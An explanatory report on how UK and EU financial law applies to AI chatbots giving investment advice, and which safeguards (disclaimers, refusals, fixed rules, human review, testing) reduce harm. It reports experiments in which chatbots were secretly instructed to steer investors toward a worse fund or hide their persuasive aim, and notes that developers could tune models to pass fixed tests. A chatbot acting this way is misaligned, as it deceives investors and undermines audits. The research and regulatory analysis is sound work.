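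In August 2026, Fatchett challenged this position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, an article in the trade publication Professional Adviser. Fatchett asked several widely available models for specific financial advice, to test whether users really receive no regulated advice. Fatchett concedes that there are "genuine legal complications", but argues that the FCA's conclusion needs serious scrutiny.

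The FCA's guidance gives that challenge considerable support. *PERG 8.30 Medium used to give advice or information* lists interactive software alongside telephone calls and letters as a way to give advice, and the medium generally makes no difference. Under the same guidance, buy, sell or hold signals produced by a program are, as a general rule, advice from whoever is responsible for providing the software. The FCA quoted this guidance in January 2025 to a company whose AI helps financial advisers with their paperwork, according to *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025) from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators. A chatbot that answers "Northmill is a buy at $40" seems to meet all five conditions, and the lack of any personal details is no defence for a provider without authorisation.

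The FCA has several possible replies:

- **The business test.** The provider has to give advice by way of business, and it could say that its business is a general assistant. But subscriptions are commercial, and chatbots answer questions about shares every day.
- **The user's control.** Software signals are not the provider's advice if the user has to set enough of the parameters to count as having generated them. This might cover an investor who supplies her own formula, as in the structured prompt that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested. It is much less convincing for someone who types "Is Northmill a buy?"
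- **The exclusion for publications.** The law exempts written advice in periodicals and in services of regularly updated news or information, provided that their principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to invest. A chatbot's principal purpose is certainly wider than that, but it is doubtful whether a private conversation is a news or information service of this kind.
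- **Other exclusions.** One covers advice that is a necessary part of some other business and carries no separate charge. Another covers some overseas companies that British customers approach themselves. A share tip is hardly a necessary part of a general assistant, and the overseas exclusion depends partly on what the company does from any British office.

*PART II SPECIFIED ACTIVITIES* of the Regulated Activities Order, the law that defines what the FCA regulates, contains the publications exclusion and lists the other exclusions. Whether an exclusion applies depends on the provider, the product and sometimes the individual question, so whether chatbot users receive regulated advice is better judged case by case than ruled out in general.

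The FCA's stated reason is that the tools are not set up for financial advice. This is relevant mainly to the business test and the publications exclusion, and it is not one of the five conditions either. The reason has also become weaker since March, because OpenAI now offers American users a finance feature that reads their brokerage accounts. If that feature came to Britain, it would be hard to describe it as not set up for financial questions.

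Fatchett's side therefore has the stronger argument on the definition, but the business test and the exclusions leave doubt about whether any provider is breaking the law. The FCA's view does not bind the courts. The FCA may also be cautious for practical reasons, since advising without authorisation can be a criminal offence. If it declared that general-purpose chatbots were doing this, their makers would have to get authorised or block many questions, including many from people who have no other source of help.

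### From the Mills Review to October 2026

The FCA's board had already asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. In *The Mills Review*, published on 6 July, Mills (2026) concluded that the regulatory framework was sound overall but that its perimeter needed attention.

Mills describes five stages of growing autonomy, from a person using AI as a tool to an AI that acts within agreed limits while the person watches. In the middle stage, the AI recommends and the person decides. Chatbots that suggest shares reached this stage some time ago. The review concludes overall that existing rules still work well at this stage, but its detailed assessment finds a strain on the regulatory perimeter, because personalised recommendations can resemble regulated advice while remaining outside regulation.

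The first of Mills's seven recommendations was that the FCA study general-purpose language models outside the perimeter, finishing within three to six months, or by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The study would cover how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm might result. Lawyers would examine how the line between advice and guidance applies in a conversation and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. They would also examine the rules on financial promotions, which restrict invitations to invest and could apply to a chatbot even if its answers are not advice. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter or do neither. Mills's call for legal work on these points suggests that the law is less clear than the perimeter report implied.

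Mills's concern is partly about competition. Authorised firms told the review that the rules stop them from giving support as personal as a chatbot's. Since April 2026 they have been able to offer "targeted support", the FCA's term for suggestions designed for groups of customers with shared characteristics, but a chatbot can respond to one person's salary, debts and plans. Robinhood's chief legal counsel made a similar complaint about American rules.

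The gap could widen if chatbot makers start to earn money from referrals or paid placement. Mills fears these practices could become established before regulators respond. One remedy would be to give regulators new powers over specific activities, without requiring full authorisation. Another would be to let authorised firms use AI to give more individual help, once the technology makes fewer mistakes. That could be valuable in a country where only about 9% of consumers get traditional regulated advice.

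The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into its existing work. Rusu asked the makers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers but set no deadline. The FCA also published examples of good practice for the firms it does regulate but added no requirements. It repeated that firms are responsible for AI services they buy from others.

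Rusu acknowledged that the boundary was becoming blurred, but said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit", as Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, was firmer, saying the regulator would not press for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Her statement appears to rule out one of the three outcomes the study was supposed to consider, and it came 11 weeks before the end of the period Mills had allowed for the study.

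Disclaimers can usefully tell investors what protection they lack. In an April survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew that someone who took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to recourse. But the FCA tells firms that a disclaimer often does not change what a communication is. If a chatbot's answer is regulated advice, a clearer warning will not make it lawful.

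### Where a British investor can take a complaint

Suppose an investor loses £8,000 after an authorised firm's AI adviser recommends a risky fund for her house deposit. She complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If she isn't satisfied, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and decides what is fair and reasonable. If she accepts its decision, the firm has to comply, even if it blames the software.

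If the firm has failed and can't pay, she can claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which covers investment claims up to £85,000 per person per firm. To get compensation through either body, she needs to show that the firm did something wrong, such as ignoring the date when she needed her money, and not just that an investment fell.

If she followed the same recommendation from a general-purpose chatbot, neither route is open. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman has said "advice" from unregulated AI platforms is outside its remit and that consumers may have to look elsewhere. She could sue the provider, but she would have to pay for the case and overcome the provider's terms of use. Consumer law may help, though Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper that found its effectiveness against AI harms depends on the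 context.

Buying a fund through an authorised broker doesn't give an investor recourse for a chatbot's bad tip. If the broker only carried out her order, she can complain about how it handled the order, but not about the tip. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS) may protect her if the broker collapses and her assets are missing, but it won't compensate her for choosing a bad fund.

Even if a court agreed with Fatchett, she would not gain access to either scheme for advice she has already taken, because both generally cover only firms that were authorised when they gave the advice. A provider that should have been authorised but wasn't would be in legal trouble, but its customer still couldn't take a complaint to an ombudsman.

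### Personal advice under EU law

The EU's main law on investment services, a 2014 directive known as MiFID II, defines investment advice as giving a client personal recommendations about financial instruments, whether or not the client asked for them. Better Regulation's *Article 9 Investment advice* gives the detailed definition of a personal recommendation, which is almost the same as Britain's. The FCA still draws on guidance that European regulators wrote in 2010.

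The EU has no equivalent of Britain's wider test for companies without a licence. Under MiFID II, "Northmill is a buy at $40" is not investment advice, whoever says it, because it doesn't refer to the investor. "Put $5,000 of your savings into Northmill, since you're young and don't mind risk" is investment advice because it is a personal recommendation.

A chatbot's maker may still have a defence for the second answer, because MiFID II exempts people who give investment advice in the course of another professional activity, provided that nobody pays specifically for the advice. The maker could argue that it runs a general assistant and charges users the same subscription whether or not they ask about shares. That argument would be much weaker for a paid finance feature. A regulator could also reply that a company answering such questions every day is in the advice business, although the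 exemption does not specify how often a company can give advice before it no longer qualifies.

An authorised firm must assess suitability before it makes a personal recommendation, and it must not make one if it can't get the information it needs. The EU rules list the client's ability to bear losses separately from risk tolerance, so an adviser that relied almost entirely on stated risk tolerance would break them.

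The detailed rules also require firms to take reasonable steps to make sure that the client's information is reliable. Firms must ask questions the client is likely to understand and check her answers for obvious inconsistencies. If a client described herself as cautious and a month later as "aggressive", an AI adviser that accepted the new answer without asking why it had changed would probably breach these rules.

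Under Article 54 of the same rules, a firm that gives advice wholly or partly through an automated system remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment. The firm could not defend a bad recommendation by saying that its language model behaved unpredictably. This is the clearest difference between a licensed AI adviser and a chatbot in the EU, because only the licensed firm has to consider the investor's full circumstances.

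The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, applied these principles to AI in a public statement in May 2024. It told firms that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. It also asked firms to test and monitor their systems, keep records of how they use AI, and control how staff use outside tools such as ChatGPT, with or without approval. The statement explained existing duties without creating new ones.

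In March 2025 ESMA and the national regulators warned investors that publicly available AI tools are generally not authorised or supervised to give investment advice, that their answers can be wrong or out of date, and that people should not base investment decisions on them alone. They also urged caution about sharing personal information. But a chatbot needs personal details, such as the date of a house purchase, to give suitable advice.

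### Verdicts that someone publishes

A verdict too general to be investment advice can still fall under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. The regulation defines an investment recommendation as information that explicitly or implicitly suggests an investment strategy and is intended for distribution channels or the public. This includes an opinion on a share's present or future price, so "Northmill is undervalued" can count even without the word "buy".

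Whether a verdict counts as an investment recommendation depends on who produces it. An indirect suggestion is enough if it comes from an investment firm, an independent analyst or a company whose main business is producing recommendations. A verdict from anyone else counts only if it directly proposes a particular investment decision. A broker that shows every customer an AI-generated label saying "Northmill: bullish" is probably publishing a recommendation. An ordinary investor who posts that Northmill has a bright future probably isn't, but she would be if she told her followers to buy it.

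Anyone who produces or spreads a recommendation must take reasonable care to present it objectively and must disclose interests and conflicts. Detailed rules require producers to separate facts from opinions and label forecasts clearly. Professionals have further duties, such as explaining the basis of a valuation and warning of the risks. Someone who published an AI-generated verdict with an invented profit figure without checking it would breach the duty of reasonable care.

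A chatbot's private reply is probably not an investment recommendation in this sense, because the provider intends it for one person. If she copies the reply into a forum post, she becomes the person who spreads it and has to disclose that she owns the shares. The AI-written posts that Hirshleifer and colleagues studied were on American sites, but the regulation can apply to posts from anywhere if the share trades on an EU market. The regulation also prohibits spreading false or misleading signals about a share if the person spreading them knew, or should have known, that they were false. Repeating a chatbot's error would not automatically be an offence, but someone who had made no attempt to check it would have a poor defence. Britain kept its own version of these rules when it left the EU.

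### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not list investment advice as a high-risk use of AI. The high-risk financial uses are assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices or judging risks in life and health insurance. A company that builds a robo-adviser therefore avoids the Act's heaviest duties, such as formal risk management and human oversight, unless its product also has a high-risk use.

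One argument for this choice is that MiFID II already regulates advisers closely. That argument holds for authorised firms, but not for a general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims the exemption for unpaid advice. The Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. None of these duties requires a share recommendation to suit the person who receives it. This could change, because the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within the areas it covers, which include access to essential private services.

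### One conversation under both regimes

The table applies the legal definitions to the content of five answers given to an investor, before any business test or exclusion. The FCA's position is that a general-purpose chatbot gives no regulated advice in any of them.

| Answer | Britain, provider without a licence | Britain, authorised broker | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northmill's sales rose 6% last year" | Information | Information | Information |
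| "Keep 60% in shares and 40% in bonds" | Generic advice, not regulated | Generic advice, not regulated | Not investment advice |
| "Northmill is a buy at $40" | Regulated advice | Not regulated advice unless it is personal | Not investment advice unless it is personal |
| "You're 34 and don't mind risk, so put $5,000 into Northmill" | Regulated advice | Personal recommendation | Personal recommendation |
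| A week later, in the same chat: "Yes, Northmill is still a buy" | Regulated advice | Probably a personal recommendation | Probably a personal recommendation |

For an unlicensed provider in Britain, regulated advice begins with the third answer, when the chatbot gives an opinion on a particular share. In the EU, it begins with the fourth, when the chatbot uses the investor's age and attitude to risk. A British broker with permission to trade but not to advise could give the third answer but not the fourth.

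The last answer is almost identical to the third, but it probably has a different status for the broker and in the EU, because the investor has already described herself and can reasonably assume that the assistant remembers. A firm that wants to give only general verdicts would have to make clear that it isn't using what she said, or stop the assistant from answering.

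## Which safeguards make AI investment advice safer?

Disclaimers are the cheapest safeguard, but the evidence so far suggests they are one of the weakest. Designs in which tested rules choose the portfolio look more promising, though their record comes mainly from robo-advisers that don't rely on a chatbot. An adviser can ask a client why her risk answer has changed. Investors can improve a single answer, for example by attaching a company's filings or asking the model to consider that a recent trend might reverse. But a beginner may not know that these steps help, so she depends on the safeguards the provider has built in.

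### Do people heed disclaimers?

A disclaimer helps only if the reader notices it, understands it and acts differently. The last step seems the hardest. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images with an AI's help. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and some got advice that only implied the answer. Warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Making the advice harder to use could reduce reliance on it without helping people tell good advice from bad. An investor who reacts that way would be as likely to ignore a sensible suggestion to diversify as a bad share tip.

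In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested the wording "This is general information, not financial advice" alongside similar warnings about medicine and AI. The 52 participants rated, on a five-point scale, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Bold warnings after the text averaged 3.40 and banners above it 3.26, but the differences between placements were not statistically significant. Participants gave an average of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings are a poor measure of influence. Some participants took the AI warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more, which is worth testing in a larger study.

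*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides better evidence from its experiment with two funds that differed only in fees. The researchers secretly told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote either the better fund or the worse one. Some investors also learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund. Without advice, 63.7% did.

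| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Untrained person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The disclosure did not measurably change the chatbot's influence. But investors did not learn which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to correct the advice.

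A specific disclosure may work better than a general warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment from July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Terra argued for an assigned position. One group saw an "AI-generated" label. A second group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its assigned position and the order to hide its aim. Disclosing these instructions reduced persuasion. The experiment wasn't about investing, but a bank could similarly tell customers that its assistant favours the bank's own funds. Customers could read this in a few seconds, whereas a vague warning on every answer may lead them to skip all warnings.

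### Refusals and the providers' own rules

A provider can train a model to decline personal recommendations, or add a separate filter that blocks them. Either method prevents some bad advice but also blocks good advice. The house buyer from earlier needs to hear that money she'll need next year shouldn't be in shares. A chatbot can state that as a general principle without recommending a portfolio, so one that refuses only personal recommendations can still help her.

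The main providers' published policies are less strict than they first appear. They mostly restrict what customers do with the models:

| Provider | Version | What the policy restricts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) | Effective 20 November 2026 | Building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional |
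| Anthropic's *Usage Policy* | Effective 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas | Personalised recommendations to buy, sell, hold or allocate among specific investments, unless a qualified person reviews them first and the recipient knows that AI was involved |
| Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) | Last modified 17 December 2024 | Automated decisions in finance that materially harm someone's rights without human supervision, and deceptive claims of financial expertise |

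None of these rules clearly stops an investor from asking about her own savings. OpenAI's old usage policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", and the new one refers specifically to tools that advise others. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, explained that even under the old policy, users could ask for financial advice and the tools worked as before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users.

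OpenAI's rule also depends on when advice requires a licence, a question American regulators have left open. Anthropic's rule avoids this by describing the recommendation itself, but it is less clear about someone who asks Claude for advice and acts on it alone. The policy requires review before a recommendation reaches "an individual who might rely on it", which suggests a firm advising a client, but it also requires review before anyone uses the recommendation to implement a decision.

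No published test seems to have measured whether the companies' products follow these policies on investments. The nearest equivalent is *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), which looks for answers that amount to practising law without a licence. According to the paper, outsiders can't fully reproduce a commercial chatbot's behaviour because it depends on the company's filters as well as the model. An audit of investment advice would have the same problem.

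Models often answer a question and also refer the user to a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health treatment from 41 models and found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Referrals were less common when the question appeared to come from a clinician (66%) than from a patient or caregiver (95%). If models treat financial questions the same way, an investor who writes like a professional may see fewer warnings.

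### Rewriting a bullish answer

Another safeguard is to give a probability, a range and the strongest opposing case instead of a one-word verdict. Suppose the owner of the 200 Northmill shares from earlier, now worth $40 each, asks whether the price will recover. The figures below are invented.

- **Original answer.** "Northmill looks undervalued. Sales are still growing and the market has overreacted. The shares should recover within a year, so they're a buy at $40."
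- **Rewritten answer.** "In the past, 54 out of 100 shares in similar companies rose over the following year. In the middle 80% of cases, a $40 share ended the year between $26 and $60. Northmill's sales rose 6% last year, which supports a recovery. The strongest argument against one is that profit fell 8%, so the company now keeps about 13% less profit from each dollar of sales. I have no evidence that other investors have overlooked the sales growth. There is about a one-in-ten chance that your 200 shares will lose more than $2,800 over the year, so consider when you'll need the money."

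The second answer is still mildly bullish, but the owner can see how weak the verdict is. A separate program should calculate the 54% and the range from past prices, because a language model's own probabilities may be badly calibrated. The provider should also check later whether about 54% of shares given that forecast rose.

The evidence that this format would improve decisions is only indirect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises another study in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Overreliance was lower when sources were cited or when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. The opposing case might help by exposing such an inconsistency, but fluent arguments on both sides could also make a poor forecast look thorough.

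The rewritten answer takes longer to read and gives less direction. That matters because advisers in the two-fund experiment were about 35 percentage points more likely to succeed when they made a clear recommendation. Hedging makes sense for a share forecast, which should have little influence, but not for telling someone which of two otherwise identical funds costs less. American brokers would also have to check whether the price range breaks FINRA's restrictions on predictions.

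### Letting fixed rules choose

In a fixed-rule design, the language model collects the client's details and explains the result, while ordinary software chooses the portfolio. A rule might keep money the client needs within three years out of shares, whatever she says about risk. The firm can test that rule on thousands of invented clients before anyone relies on it. Anthropic exempts fixed rules from its review requirement if the model exercises no judgment about the individual, which gives developers a reason to build products this way.

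Brière, Huynh and Niall, who work for the asset manager Amundi, report on a robo-adviser in an employee savings plan. It recommended a portfolio and sent alerts when the investor's holdings drifted, but the investor decided whether to act. People who signed up raised their allocation to shares by 3% from an average of 22% and began to rebalance regularly. Their risk-adjusted returns improved by about 2% a year after fees between 2016 and 2021. Fully automatic rebalancing would have earned only slightly more on average than leaving the decision to investors. But people who choose to sign up may differ from other savers, and Amundi has a commercial interest in the result.

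Rules are most reliable when the right answer doesn't depend on a forecast. In the two-fund experiment, each provider charged a fee β on every purchase and took a fraction α of the final value. For an investor who puts in x each period, the final value is proportional to

(x − β)(1 − α)

Suppose two funds track the same index. Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 6% at the end, and fund B charges $4 per purchase and 1% at the end. Before any market gain or loss, an investor who puts in $50 each time gets 49 × 0.94 = $46.06 per purchase from A and 46 × 0.99 = $45.54 from B, so A is better. At $100, the figures are $93.06 and $95.04, so B is better. These rankings hold however the market moves, because it affects both funds equally.

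GPT-5 mini picked the better fund 99% of the time when Greubel and colleagues asked it neutrally. It misled investors because it followed instructions to do so, so a more capable model wouldn't have solved the problem. The researchers propose a screen that blocks a fund if an equivalent one is always at least as good after costs, unless the firm documents a reason specific to the client.

Fixed rules can't correct a mistake in the information they receive. If the model misses a customer's house purchase, the software will produce the wrong portfolio. The model could also undermine a sound portfolio by explaining it badly. Amundi's email assistant limits this second risk by answering from material that its legal department has approved. Another model scores every reply, and staff take over when necessary. This makes the assistant less flexible, because an unusual question may have no approved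 answer.

### What a human reviewer adds

Review by a licensed adviser, perhaps the most natural safeguard, may not make AI investment advice more accurate. In a field experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 27 bankers an AI's assessment of the risk that borrowers would default on loans, and let the bankers make the final recommendation on whether to invest. The bankers departed from the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases. Their accuracy was three percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

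Customers were still more likely to follow the reviewed advice. They followed it just as closely when they thought a banker had produced it alone. A follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable but did not make them think the advice was better. If the advice were bad, that comfort would make the harm worse.

The study used a loan-default model in 2021, not a chatbot, and the bankers saw the same seven facts as the AI. An adviser who can ask the house buyer when she needs her money has a better chance of improving the AI's advice. Review is more likely to help if the adviser has time to ask such questions and authority to reject what the AI recommends.

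Human review also costs money. If an adviser charges $200 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $50, which is 0.25% of a $20,000 portfolio but 2.5% of a $2,000 one. A cheaper system could send only some cases to a person, such as clients who have short time horizons or ask to take much more risk. It would still miss clients whose problems the software did not detect.

### What testing before release can miss

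Britain's AI Live Testing scheme lets firms test AI with support from the FCA and Advai, an AI evaluation company. The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, and some of the projects involved financial advice. Firms in the scheme work on how to evaluate a system, manage its risks and monitor it once customers use it. A second group was due to start testing in April 2026. The FCA set no public pass mark when it announced the scheme, and taking part does not certify that a product gives suitable advice.

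Testing can reveal faults that appear often enough to measure. A firm could change one detail about an invented client, such as the date of a house purchase, and check whether the portfolio changes. It could also ask the same question 100 times, or tell the system to promote an overpriced fund and check whether its filters catch the recommendation. Bakshi and colleagues recommend testing with a firm's own returning clients, partly because a developer could tune a model to pass a fixed test without improving its advice.

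*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, scores a whole conversation zero if the adviser promises guaranteed returns even once, or urges a client to borrow or invest everything without checking suitability and controlling the risk. These rules catch obvious misconduct, but an adviser could follow them and still recommend putting too much of a house deposit into shares. The personalisation score also ignores details missing from the test, so it may not penalise an adviser for failing to ask about them.

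Rare faults are harder to find. If a system gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 independent test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million customers with one conversation each would receive about 3,000 dangerous answers. A short trial also can't show whether a retirement portfolio works over 30 years, or what happens when thousands of customers ask the same assistant about a market crash at once. Firms therefore need to keep checking answers after release and repeat the tests whenever they change the model.

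### Access without lower standards

One argument against heavy restriction is that many small investors may have no better source of advice. Baeckström and Matkovskyy describe human financial advice as costly, biased and skewed towards the wealthy. Someone with $2,000 to invest may never find an adviser willing to take her on. If a chatbot refuses to help, she may turn to social media or leave long-term savings in cash. No study seems to have tracked what people do after such a refusal.

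A broad refusal to discuss investments could also remove useful warnings, such as that a guaranteed 20% return is probably a scam. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tested seven models with investors who were keen on fraudulent schemes and pressed the models to agree. The models switched to endorsing the investment in only 0.27% of cases. The paper argues for audits of particular models rather than blanket restrictions, with limits on both excessive warnings and missed frauds.

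Wider access to advice doesn't justify lower standards. Free access to a chatbot that promotes the worse fund, as in the two-fund experiment, would harm more investors. In the University of Bayreuth's statement on the study, Herweg argues that providers should have to align AI advice with customers' interests and submit it to monitoring and audits.

Such a standard need not require an adviser for every question. A provider could reject needlessly expensive funds, ask when the client needs the money before suggesting an allocation, and keep records that an auditor can check. Clients would have to answer a few more questions and providers' costs would rise somewhat, and small firms might find the audits expensive. But someone with $2,000 could still get help, and these measures address known faults more directly than another disclaimer that says "this is not financial advice".
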